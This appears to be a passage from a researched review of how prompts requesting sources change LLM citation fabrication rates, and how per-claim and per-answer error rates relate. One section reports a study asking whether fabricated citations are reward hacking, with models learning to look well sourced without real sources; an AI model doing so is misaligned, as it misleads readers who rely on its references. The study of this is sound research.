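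None of the three main studies tested how changing the prompt affects the rate of invalid citations. Rao and colleagues did not collect the DRBench answers themselves, so they could not control the prompts. For ExpertQA, they told every model to cite academic or scholarly sources, so there is no comparison without that instruction. Das and colleagues used one standard prompt throughout.

Published papers do not record the prompts used to find their references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that none of its ten models gave citations without being asked, which suggests that many fabricated references begin with a request for sources. The wording of that request could matter a great deal, but it cannot be recovered from the reference list, because an author who demanded ten recent papers could print the same fabricated reference as one who asked only for sources the model was sure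 of.

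## Experiments that change the citation instruction

A citation instruction can change a measured error rate in two ways. It can change the answer, because a model may add claims, drop claims or invent references to satisfy the request. It can also change which claims get checked, because most studies check only claims that have a source. The second effect can raise or lower the rate even if the model writes the same sentences.

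Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the history of tea with ten claims, eight true and two false. It writes the same ten claims under three instructions, and only the citations change. A checker fails each cited claim whose source doesn't exist or doesn't support it.

| Instruction | Claims cited | Cited claims that fail | Measured failure rate | False claims in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
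| Cite only sources you are sure of | 3 | 0 | 0% | 2 of 10 |
| Cite sources where they help | 5 | 1 | 20% | 2 of 10 |
| Cite a source for every claim | 10 | 4 | 40% | 2 of 10 |

When every claim needs a source, both false claims fail, and so do two true claims for which the model has no good source. The failure rate is twice that of the middle row, although the text is just as accurate.

The two effects can also be opposite. If the instruction to cite a source made the model drop one of the false claims, three of the nine remaining claims would fail. The measured rate would be 33%, still above 20%, but the share of false claims would have fallen from 20% to 11%. Separating the two effects therefore requires checking uncited claims as well.

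### With and without a request for sources

The simplest experiment is to ask the same questions with and without a request for references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* included this control, and a program found no formal citations in the 3,030 answers written without the request. Naser concludes that the prompt causes hallucinated citations and that models have no built-in tendency to produce them.

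That is true in the narrow sense that a model can't fabricate a reference it doesn't give. The answers may still have contained false claims, which the study did not check for. The program also applied a stricter rule to the control answers. It counted a citation only if it found at least two of the following: an author with a year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI or a volume and page number. A mention of "Smith (2019)" alone would not have counted.

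Search-backed products usually cite sources without being asked, so asking for them has less effect. *Sources of Truth* (2026) asked three such products mental health questions with and without the sentence "List your Sources."

| Product | Citations per answer, question only | Citations per answer, sources requested |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 27.3 | 37.2 |
| Google AI Overview | 13.4 | 12.3 |
| Perplexity | 9.2 | 10.3 |

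Only ChatGPT's answers changed much. The count alone doesn't show whether its ten extra citations support claims that previously had no source or add second and third sources to claims that already had one.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports a more detailed comparison, using 900 questions about US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third of the questions concern well-known works, a third obscure ones, and a third works that do not exist. The main experiment used three families of open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, each at four stages of training. The first stage is a *base model*, trained only to continue text. The other three are *post-trained*, meaning their developers trained them further to follow instructions and give better answers.

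Every model answered every question under four prompts, three of which appear in the table. The middle columns include the base models, but the last column does not.

| Prompt | Answers with a citation | Citations per answer | Post-trained models' answers with a fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 67.7% | 0.87 | 39.5% |
| Write a thorough answer of several paragraphs | 70.2% | 0.97 | 47.1% |
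| Give at least two academic citations | 66.6% | 1.48 | 68.9% |

Asking post-trained models for citations raised the share of their answers that contained a fabricated citation by about 29 percentage points. Asking for a thorough answer, without mentioning sources, raised it by less than eight points, so longer answers probably explain only a small part of the increase.

These are response-level rates, so part of the increase could come from answers having more citations. In a later analysis of 15 models, Naboulsi found that the request multiplied the odds of a fabricated citation by a factor 6.75 times as large in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced that ratio to 2.28, so much of the difference, but not all of it, comes from post-trained models citing more.

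The size of the increase also depends on the checking method. It is about 40 points in a statistical model that accounts for differences between questions and between models, and about 26 under the procedure Naboulsi planned in advance. The second estimate is lower because that procedure accepted database matches without rechecking them, and some of those matches were wrong.

The questions in the question-only prompt ask about particular works, which amounts to a mild request for sources. This is presumably why two-thirds of the answers cited something, while Naser's control answers cited nothing. The experiment is therefore better read as a comparison between a mild request and a firm one.

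Base models responded less consistently. In the three original base models, fabrication fell when the prompt asked for citations, and for Llama 3.1 70B it dropped from 23.0% of answers to 0.2%. Base models often ignore instructions, so this drop is not a sign of caution. The OLMo 2 base model, for example, gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers across all the prompts. In a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which Naboulsi added later, fabrication rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) also found little difference in citation accuracy between the base and instruction-trained versions of a newer Qwen model, so the contrast between base and post-trained models may not hold for every family.

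Naboulsi tested whether fabricated citations are a form of *reward hacking*, in which training rewards a model for looking well sourced and the model learns to look that way without having real sources. Naboulsi concluded that this is possible but not proven. A model that simply follows the instruction to give two citations, whether or not it knows any, would produce the same results.

The results may not carry over to commercial models, which the main experiment did not include. In a pilot with one small commercial model, asking for a longer answer led to slightly more fabrication than asking for citations, the reverse of the main finding.

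Naboulsi also counted citations rather than claims. Naboulsi planned to record real sources that fail to support their claims, but the study's judge recorded none, more likely because the method was limited than because every source supported its claim. There seems to be no published experiment in which models answer the same questions with and without a request for citations, and the claims in both sets of answers are counted and checked. The checking in *HALLUHARD* comes close to this, but its citation instruction never changes. The evidence suggests that a firm request for sources can produce more fabricated references, at least in mid-sized open models. It is unknown whether such a request makes the rest of the answer more or less accurate.

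### Permission to leave out a source

Naboulsi's fourth prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing or giving a wrong citation. Compared with the question alone, the share of answers with a citation fell by more than half, to 31.9%, and the number of citations per answer fell from 0.87 to 0.46. The study's totals imply that at most about 18% of the post-trained models' answers to this prompt contained a fabricated citation, compared with 39.5% for the question alone.

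That is a large reduction for a short addition to the prompt, but the addition may also have removed some correct citations, since a third of the questions concern well-known works. The value of the permission also depends on what replaced the citations. A statement that the model knew of no source is useful to the reader. If the model instead made the same claim and left out the source, the claim was just as doubtful and the reader had less to check, as in the first row of the tea example.

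Telling a model to leave out what it is unsure of does not reliably prevent fabrication. Niimi told GPT-4.1 to leave uncertain fields blank, and 17% of the references still matched no real work. Naser told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, and 41.7% of the references failed the matching test, although the test also rejected some real works. Neither study repeated its questions without this instruction, so it might still have lowered the rates. Naser's prompt also asked for at least eight papers on each topic, so a model that was confident about fewer than eight could not follow both instructions.

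### Date limits and longer lists

Other instructions leave the request for sources in place and change its terms. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* compared five prompts, using the same 144 questions and the same four closed-book models each time:

- **Baseline:** write one academic paragraph with exactly five citations.
- **Date window:** do the same, but cite only works from a given range of years. Every range ended in 2025, and the typical range covered five years.
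- **Survey:** write a review of related work, organised into three or four categories, with eight citations.
- **Non-disclosure:** write the baseline paragraph, but do not claim access to memorised training documents. Some commercial writing assistants have policies like this.
- **Combined:** follow all three of these constraints, with eight citations.

The table shows the existence rate for each model and prompt.

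| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1% | 23.5% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Date window | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Survey | 47.5% | 20.3% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Non-disclosure | 34.9% | 17.5% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| Combined | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The date window had the worst effect of any single constraint. Claude Sonnet's existence rate fell by more than two-thirds, and the share of its references that the program labelled as fabricated rose from 15.7% to 34.7%. Only 1.5% of its references fell outside the requested years, so checking the years alone would not have revealed the problem.

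The combined prompt gave the lowest rates of valid citations for all four models, but for Claude Sonnet the rate was only slightly lower than with the date window alone. The date window probably accounts for most of the decline.

The likely reason for the fall is that the models' training data included little about recent papers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so their training data can't have included papers from the last year of each window. A window from 1990 to 1995 might have caused a smaller fall, but Zhao, Tang and Qian did not test one. Gaps in the databases' coverage of new papers could also explain part of the fall.

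*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found a similar pattern with a milder instruction. Its prompts for open requests differed in one phrase, and the failure rate was 74.1% when they asked for "recent and influential" papers and 55.0% when they asked for "seminal and foundational" papers. All ten models did worse when asked for recent work, by 12 points (GPT-5-mini) to 24 points (Llama 4 Scout).

The survey prompt raised Claude Sonnet's existence rate from 38.1% to 47.5% but lowered Qwen's from 9.0% to 2.0%. The changes for GPT-4o and Llama were small, and GPT-4o's could easily be due to chance. Zhao, Tang and Qian suggest that Claude Sonnet could cite enough real papers to fill a longer list. Qwen may have run out of real papers sooner.

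Even when the existence rate rises, readers can meet just as many bad references if answers also give more references. Multiplying Claude Sonnet's rates by the number of references it gave shows how many bad references each answer contained on average.

| Prompt | References | Existing | Unresolved | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Survey | 8.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
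| Date window | 5.0 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

The fabrication rate was almost the same for the baseline and survey prompts, at 15.7% and 16.1%, but the survey answers contained about 60% more fabricated references because they were longer. If 16 in 35 of the unresolved references are also counted as fabricated, the proportion the researchers found when they checked by hand, the rate is 37% for the baseline prompt and 33% for the survey prompt. The survey answers still contain more fabricated references, at 2.6 per answer compared with 1.8. A user who wants as many real sources as possible, and will check them all, would still do better with the survey prompt because it gave twice as many real sources.

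The survey prompt changed both the structure of the answer and the number of citations, so its results don't isolate the effect of the number. Testing that would require a prompt for eight citations in a single paragraph. Two other studies varied only the number. *GhostCite* found no consistent difference between asking for 10, 20 and 30 references. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* asked for 5, 10 or 15 and found that accuracy was highest for the first two references in an answer and dropped sharply after that.

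These findings are compatible. If a model gives the references it knows best first, most of the decline in accuracy has already happened by the tenth, and asking for another 20 makes little difference to the error rate. Asking for two references might then produce a noticeably lower error rate than asking for ten. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* also varied the citation style, which had almost no effect on accuracy.

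The non-disclosure prompt had little effect on Claude Sonnet or Qwen and slightly lowered the existence rates of the other two models. It also made models leave out DOIs more often, and Llama's references were 11 points less likely to include one. Zhao, Tang and Qian point out that the DOI is the strongest clue their program has, so the program may label some real works unresolved without it. Part of the fall in existence rates could therefore come from references that are harder to check rather than from more fabricated ones.

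All these results come from one wording per prompt and older models without web search. A date limit should matter less to a system that can search for recent papers, but the experiment did not test such a system.

### Asking for quotes that cover the whole claim

Instructions can also specify how much evidence a citation must show. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions using sections of four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. A program chose the sections once for each question, so every model answered it from the same text. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a word-for-word quote from the guideline after each claim.

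In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The attached quote covered the aspirin, the dose and the benefit but not the twelfth week, so a reader would need to open the guideline to check the timing.

The study scores answers in stages. After a language model has picked out the sentences that make a clinical claim, each claim must pass three tests:

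1. It has a quote attached.
2. At least one attached quote really appears in the cited section, apart from small differences in formatting.
3. The genuine quotes support every part of the claim, according to a judge.

The *certified claim rate* is the share of all claims that pass all three tests. The *strict support rate* is the share of claims passing the first two tests that also pass the third. If 80 of 100 claims have a genuine quote and the quotes fully support 40 of those 80, the certified claim rate is 40% and the strict support rate is 50%.

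Zhang and colleagues first told the models to provide a "SHORT verbatim passage". They then reran all the models with one instruction changed, telling them to provide a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes". The strict support rate rose for every model, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. The table shows four of the models. Its second set of strict support rates was calculated from the other columns.

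| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Strict support rate | Certified claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% → 98.7% | 77% → 89% | 75.6% → 88.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% → 97.2% | 38% → 56% | 37.1% → 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99.8% → 99.3% | 67% → 68% | 66.8% → 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% → 21.1% | 36% → 39% | 13.2% → 8.3% |

For most models, the share of claims with a genuine quote hardly changed, so better support raised the certified claim rate. GPT-4.1 mini was the only model whose certified claim rate fell. Its quotes supported their claims slightly more often, but far fewer of its claims had a genuine quote. It also wrote more claims, 662 instead of 570, but the number that were fully supported fell from 75 to about 55.

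GPT-4.1 mini therefore improved on one measure and got worse on the other. Checking only claims with genuine quotes would have made the new instruction appear to help this model. The reason for the drop is unclear, but with the new prompt the model may have more often put all its quotes at the end of the answer, where they count only toward the last claim under the scoring rules. It already did this often with the original prompt.

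The stricter instruction asked for fuller evidence, but it did not seem to make models write fewer claims. Two of the weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and GLM-4.7 Flash, wrote about 15% more claims with the new prompt. The other 12 wrote almost the same total as before, 6,852 compared with 6,832. Both prompts required a quote for every claim, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without that requirement.

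The gains probably came from better quotes. Quotes were 1.27 times as long on average with the new instruction, and the evidence missing from Opus 5's quotes was usually available in the original sections. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search those sections for the missing evidence, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%.

The new instruction also dropped the word "short", so some of the improvement may come from allowing longer quotes. Testing a prompt that only removed "short" would separate this effect from that of the added wording. Longer quotes also take longer to read, and the quotes are meant to save clinicians time.

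The improvement may be somewhat smaller than in the headline comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran the original prompt three times but measured the change against the first run, when many models happened to score low. Opus 5's certified claim rate was 37.1% in that run and about 43% in the other two. Across all 14 models, the average gain in this rate is 9.1 points against the first run and 7.4 points against the average of all three.

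Both prompts also told the models to say so if the guidelines contained no answer. The scoring doesn't count such replies as claims, so a model can raise its score by declining difficult questions. If each answer makes one claim, a model that answers 50 of 100 questions and fully supports 45 claims scores 90%, while one that answers all 100 and fully supports 80 scores 80%, despite giving the reader 35 more supported claims. This should matter little here, because the researchers had the questions written from the guidelines. It would matter more in a test where many questions have no answer in the documents.

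### Citing while writing or afterwards

The 2023 ALCE experiments by Gao and colleagues are one of the few comparisons of citing while writing and adding citations afterwards. In one condition, ChatGPT was given five passages and cited them as it wrote. In the other, it answered from memory with no instruction to cite, and a search program then added citations. The experiments are too old to show much about how well current models cite.

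On ASQA, adding citations after writing the answer greatly lowered citation recall but barely changed correctness. On the other two collections, the answers written from memory were more correct. The correctness scores below measure how many of the expected facts or list items an answer contained. For lists, five correct items were enough for full marks.

| Questions | Correctness: while writing → afterwards | Citation recall: while writing → afterwards |
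|---|---|---|
| "How" and "why" questions (ELI5) | 12.0% → 18.6% | 51.1% → 15.5% |
| Lists, such as an actor's films (QAMPARI) | 20.8% → 32.9% | 20.5% → 10.0% |

Gao and colleagues read the outputs and found that irrelevant passages often distracted the model. An answer could therefore be easier to verify but contain less of what the reader wanted to know.

The list questions provide the closest approximation to a count of claims with and without a citation instruction. ChatGPT gave an average of 5.0 items when it cited passages and 17.0 when it answered from memory. The share of correct items was almost the same, at 20.8% with citations and 19.8% without. That works out to about one correct and four wrong items per answer with citations, and about three correct and 14 wrong without them.

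The version with citations also supplied five short passages and told the model to use only those. The passages may not name many films, so this restriction, rather than the citation instruction, may have shortened the lists. A cleaner test would supply the same passages in both versions and remove only the request to cite.

Gao and colleagues ran one comparison with the same passages but different instructions. The short instruction required ChatGPT to use only the search results and cite them properly. The full instruction also required a source for any factual claim, one to three documents per sentence, and no more documents than the sentence needed. On ASQA, the full instruction raised citation recall from 69.6% to 73.6%, while precision barely changed, from 73.2% to 72.5%. Adding one worked example to the full instruction similarly raised recall from 69.3% to 74.6%. Both gains are modest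 compared with the difference between citing while writing and citing afterwards.

### Citations placed in the question

Khurana and colleagues put citations in the question instead of asking for them in the answer. They gave seven models true and false claims, either alone or with a real or fabricated citation. For example, a prompt might state that plants absorb carbon dioxide, according to a named author and journal. A judge then decided whether each response was a hallucination.

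Fabricated citations made models more likely to get true claims wrong. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 22 points for Llama 3.1 8B. For GPT-5.4 mini, the error rate rose from 17.6% to 37.3%. Real citations also raised this error rate in six of the seven models, but the "real" citations for general-knowledge questions were taken from other subjects and did not match the claims.

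On false claims, fabricated citations reduced errors by 6.5 to 13.9 points in Llama, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, but raised them by up to 4.6 points in three other models. The citations also led Llama, Claude and GPT to make more errors on true claims, as one would expect if a suspicious reference made those models more inclined to reject any claim that came with it. Khurana and colleagues interpret the result for true claims as a failure to reason well under the pressure of authority, but some of these "hallucinations" may occur because models doubt a claim whose source looks fake.

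*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026), a smaller experiment, attached false citations only to false claims. Hallucinations rose in all three models tested. GPT-4o mini had the lowest rate without citations and the largest increase with them. In Khurana and colleagues' test, however, its successor GPT-5.4 mini made fewer errors on false claims when they came with fabricated citations. Whether false citations increase or reduce errors seems to depend on the model and the task.

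These experiments vary something other than a citation instruction. The prompt supplies the source, so the model doesn't have to find, recall or invent one. The score measures how the model handles the claim, not whether its citations are valid. The researchers choose the claims in advance and judge every response except a few refusals, so a model can't change which claims are judged by citing more or less. A 20-point increase on this test therefore doesn't indicate how many references the same model would fabricate if a user asked it for sources.

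The findings are more relevant to someone who pastes a paragraph with references into a chatbot and asks whether it is right, because the way the paragraph presents its sources may affect the answer. Errors on true claims tended to be most common when the citation came first, as in "According to...", and least common when the prompt gave only an author's name and a year. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference.

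## How claim counts and error rates combine

Claude Sonnet's survey answers contained more fabricated references than its shorter answers, although the fabrication rate was almost the same. The same arithmetic applies to false claims. If an answer makes *N* claims and each has a probability *h* of being wrong, then:

- **Expected errors** = *N* × *h*
- **Chance of at least one error** = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᴺ, if errors are independent

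Errors are independent if one wrong claim doesn't change the chance that the others are wrong. In that case, an answer with *N* claims, each wrong with probability *h*, is entirely right with probability (1 − *h*)^*N*.

| Claims | Claim-level rate | Expected errors | Expected correct claims | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 | 40% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.0 | 19.0 | 64% |
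| 20 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 19.5 | 40% |

A model that makes twice as many claims has to halve its error rate to keep the number of errors the same. If it makes 50% more claims, its error rate has to fall by a third. Claims can therefore become more reliable while the share of answers with an error hardly changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports this result for GPT-5.5.

### When errors cluster

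The formula for the chance that an answer contains any error assumes that errors are independent, while the formula for the expected number of errors holds either way. Suppose a model writes 100 answers with ten claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are wrong. If the errors fall at random, about 40 answers contain at least one. If each error is in a different answer, 50 answers contain one. If every claim in five answers is wrong, only those five answers contain errors. With ten claims per answer, a claim-level error rate of 5% is therefore compatible with any response-level rate from 5% to 50%.

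Errors usually cluster in the same responses, so fewer responses contain an error than if errors were independent. In *Verified Misguidance*, 62.9% of the Claude Sonnet model's responses had at least one citation that misreported its source. If those errors were independent, the figure would be about 83% for responses of average length.

Hallucinations clustered more strongly in a small study of document searches. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM 10, 100 or 300 documents and asked them five questions about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. Only 12 of the 40 answers contained a hallucination. Among those 12, Gemini's answers averaged 4 hallucinations each, NotebookLM's averaged 3 and ChatGPT's averaged 1.5.

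These averages imply about 36 errors. This total uses the number of answers per tool given in the study's methods section, because the results section swaps the numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini. If the errors had been spread randomly, they would have affected about 24 answers, twice as many as they did. Differences between the tools don't fully explain this, because Gemini's errors were also clustered. It made about 24 errors in six of its 15 answers, and a random spread would have affected about 12. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were so few answers and only one person marked them. Hagar and colleagues describe their findings as directional.

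One possible cause is that an early mistake leads to others. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, using biographies written by GPT-4o. The correlation between errors in neighbouring facts was only about 0.1, and it disappeared for facts further apart. They also falsified the first sentence of each biography, for example by changing a birth date, and had the model continue. The later sentences were 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original first sentence.

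But the correlation measures each error against that biography's own average, so it cannot show whether some biographies have higher error rates than others. Clustering seems more likely to come from some questions being harder than from one mistake leading to another. Hagar and colleagues' examples suggest that errors may also cluster because a tool repeats one kind of mistake, such as asserting without evidence who a document was written for.

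The amount of clustering also varies between models. In the GDPR test by Das and colleagues, if unsupported claims occurred independently, about 49% of GPT-5's answers with the E5 search program would contain at least one, but only 36.2% did. For GPT-4 with the same search program, the predicted and actual rates were both about 20%. No standard correction converts between per-claim and per-answer rates.

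Different definitions of an error can also create a gap between the two rates. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart published with GPT-5 in August 2025, 12.7% of claims by the older model o3 were wrong, and its answers had about nine claims each. If errors were independent, about 70% of answers would contain at least one, but the chart shows 22.0%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the claim-level rate includes minor errors and the response-level rate counts only major ones, so most of that gap may be unrelated to clustering.

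Clustering also makes a sample of claims less informative than the same number of independent claims. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the usual correction, which is to divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims per answer and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same answer. With a *ρ* of 0.1, 1,000 claims from 100 answers are only as informative as about 526 independent claims. The margin of error around a 5% error rate grows from about 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points.

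### A changing mix of claims

A single value of *h* hides how much harder some claims are to get right than others. In the invented example below, a newer model is more accurate on both easy and hard claims but also attempts more hard ones.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy claims per answer | 8, at 5% wrong | 8, at 3% wrong |
| Hard claims per answer | 2, at 30% wrong | 5, at 21% wrong |
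| Expected errors | 1.0 | 1.29 |
| Expected correct claims | 9.0 | 11.71 |
| Claim-level rate | 10% | 9.9% |
| Chance of at least one error | 67% | 76% |

The claim-level rate barely changes, although the newer model is about a third less likely to get a hard claim wrong and 40% less likely to get an easy one wrong. If it made a sixth hard claim, its rate would be 10.7%, worse than the older model's. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

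Applying both models' error rates to the same mix of easy and hard claims gives a fairer comparison of their ability. With eight easy claims and two hard ones, the newer model's error rate would be 6.6%, compared with 10% for the older one. This adjustment requires someone to sort the claims by difficulty. Readers still get more errors per answer from the newer model, along with more correct claims.

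The mix of correct and incorrect claims can also change when one model writes at greater length. Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 100 to 500 words, and the error rate rose with length from 5.5% to 9.5% of facts. If the longest biographies contained five times as many facts as the shortest, they contained nearly nine times as many errors. For descriptions of things other than people, the error rate rose less, from 1.9% to 3.1%.

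The researchers attribute the decline to the model running out of facts it knows well. In one test, they asked for either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 200 words on each of two parts. Covering two parts raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. In another, they varied how much text came before a 200-word section on the person's career. That section's accuracy stayed at about 92.5%, so length alone does not seem to be the problem. The study covers only one model, from 2024, but it is a good reason not to assume that *h* stays the same when a prompt asks for more.

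### Pooling and averaging

There are two ways to calculate a claim-level error rate, even when every claim has been checked. *Pooling* divides all the errors by all the claims. *Averaging by answer* calculates a rate for each answer and takes the mean. Suppose one answer has two claims, another has 18, and each answer contains one error. The pooled rate is 2 in 20, or 10%. The individual rates are 50% and 5.6%, so the average is 27.8%.

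The pooled error rate is the chance that a claim picked at random from the whole collection is wrong, and long answers affect it most. Averaging the error rates of individual answers gives every answer the same weight. Only the pooled rate, multiplied by the mean number of claims per answer, gives the mean number of errors per answer.

Studies don't always make clear which method they used. Das and colleagues define their claim-level rate as a share of all generated claims, which is a pooled rate. But pooled rates calculated from their counts of unsupported claims per answer differ from the published figures, so those figures are probably averages of the rates for individual answers.

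| System, GDPR questions | Published rate | Pooled rate, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, GPT-5 | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| BM25, Mixtral 8x7B | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| E5, Mixtral 8x7B | 4.7% | 4.3% |

With BM25, Mixtral's rate of unsupported claims is 2.3 times GPT-5's in the published figures but 1.5 times after pooling. The rate was higher in GPT-5's longer answers and in Mixtral's shorter ones.

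Checking a fixed number of claims from each answer brings the pooled rate closer to the average by answer. If a checker draws two claims at random from each of the two answers above, the pooled rate will be 27.8% on average, not 10%. If the checker draws up to five, as Fan and colleagues do, the short answer supplies two claims and the long one five, and the pooled rate averages about 18%. The average by answer stays at 27.8% either way, apart from chance. To recover the original pooled rate, researchers need to count all the claims in each answer and weight its sampled rate by that count.

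A sample will also miss some answers that contain an error. Five claims drawn from the 18-claim answer would include its one error only 28% of the time, so a response-level rate based on samples would be too low.

Answers that make no claims are hard to include in an average, because there is nothing to divide by. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a small Llama model with five published methods for reducing false statements. After training with one method, FAITH, the model answered in about a word, and most of its replies to general questions contained no checkable claim. Its average precision, here the share of claims that web searches supported, was 10.1% if those replies scored zero and 78.1% if they were left out.

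### Leaving claims out

Omitting a claim cannot add an error, but it lowers the claim-level rate only if the claim was more likely than average to be wrong. If the older model in the invented example dropped its two hard claims, its rate would fall from 10% to 5%. Each answer would have 0.6 fewer errors and 1.4 fewer correct claims.

On short questions, a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA.

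| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Wrong, among questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% |

The last column is calculated from the others. The newer model gave far fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones, so it seems to have declined to answer mostly when it would have been wrong. If it had declined at random, the error rate among attempted questions would have stayed the same.

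Counting only right answers ranks o4-mini slightly ahead of GPT-5-thinking-mini. One remedy is to score each right answer +1, each wrong answer −1 and each declined question 0. Per 100 questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini would then score −4 and o4-mini −51. Under this scoring, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With a three-point penalty for wrong answers, the threshold would be 75%. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does, which a general benchmark cannot measure.

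The AA-Omniscience Index also rewards right answers and penalises confident errors. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 ranked third on the index despite having the highest share of right answers, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*.

### Scores that credit useful claims

Long answers need a different kind of score because no fixed number of questions limits how much a model can say. The 2024 paper that introduced LongFact, a set of questions calling for detailed factual answers, proposed *F1@K*. It combines the accuracy of an answer with a target for how much the answer should contain. If *S* of an answer's *T* claims are supported, then:

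- **Precision**, *P* = *S* ÷ *T*
- **Recall at *K***, *R* = *S* ÷ *K*, up to a maximum of 1
- **F1@K** = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* is 0

F1@K is the *harmonic mean* of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either is low. *K* is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. Up to *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S* ÷ (*T* + *K*). Beyond *K*, further supported claims can raise the score only by raising precision.

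The main weakness is that someone has to choose *K*, and the choice can decide which answer wins.

| Answer | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 20 claims, 16 supported | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

A reader who wants five reliable facts should prefer the short answer, while one who wants a thorough overview may prefer the long one. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets *K*, the target number of claims, to the median number in the answers being compared. This adapts the target to the subject, but it also makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the study.

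Amatya and colleagues rescored the same answers with values of *K* taken from different groups of models. The original Llama model's score for biographies was 0.442 with a *K* of 5 and 0.331 with a *K* of 29. The ranking of the models for biographies stayed the same, so a comparison within one study can hold even if *K* is poorly chosen, but scores from studies with different values of *K* are not comparable. Small differences can depend on *K* even within a study. When adding one more model raised *K* from 20 to 23, the only statistically significant gain in F1@K was no longer significant.

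Sometimes the task determines *K*. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), models have to write a text containing a given list of claims, so *K* is the length of the list. For open questions, *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes collecting relevant facts from retrieved documents and measuring how many the answer covers. This replaces an arbitrary number with a list that readers can inspect, though the score depends on which documents the search finds.

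F1@K also gives credit for true claims that don't answer the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran into this problem when they used similar measures to train a model. Rewarding precision alone led to shorter, less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well left room for padding. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version correctly said that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many facts about immigration law. Their final reward has three parts:

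*S* ÷ (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *S*) + *μ* × *q*

The first part is close to precision, and the second rewards supported claims, with each additional claim worth less than the one before. In the third, *q* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over the original model's, and 0 otherwise. This formula has no *K*, but choosing the weights *λ* and *μ* involves the same kind of decision about how much detail and relevance should count.

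Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method with a tenth of the original training, and the relevance part of the reward had little influence. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 on the first part of the reward. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points for biographies and 11 to 15 for general questions in the models that wrote at length. The true effect is probably smaller, because human checkers agreed with only 55% of the filter's rejections.

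*VERISCORE* and the tests by Amatya and colleagues compare claims with web search results, so a true claim can get full credit even if its citation is fabricated. To use F1@K for citations, a checker would have to count a claim as supported only if its cited source exists and supports it.

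## Comparisons of older and newer models

In April 2026, OpenAI reported a comparison of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4's factual accuracy on de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by its earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct", but its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference between these figures to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

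### What the 23% can mean

Taken literally, the phrase means that GPT-5.5's accuracy was 1.23 times GPT-5.4's. That is impossible if more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because GPT-5.5's accuracy would then exceed 100% (100 ÷ 1.23 = 81.3).

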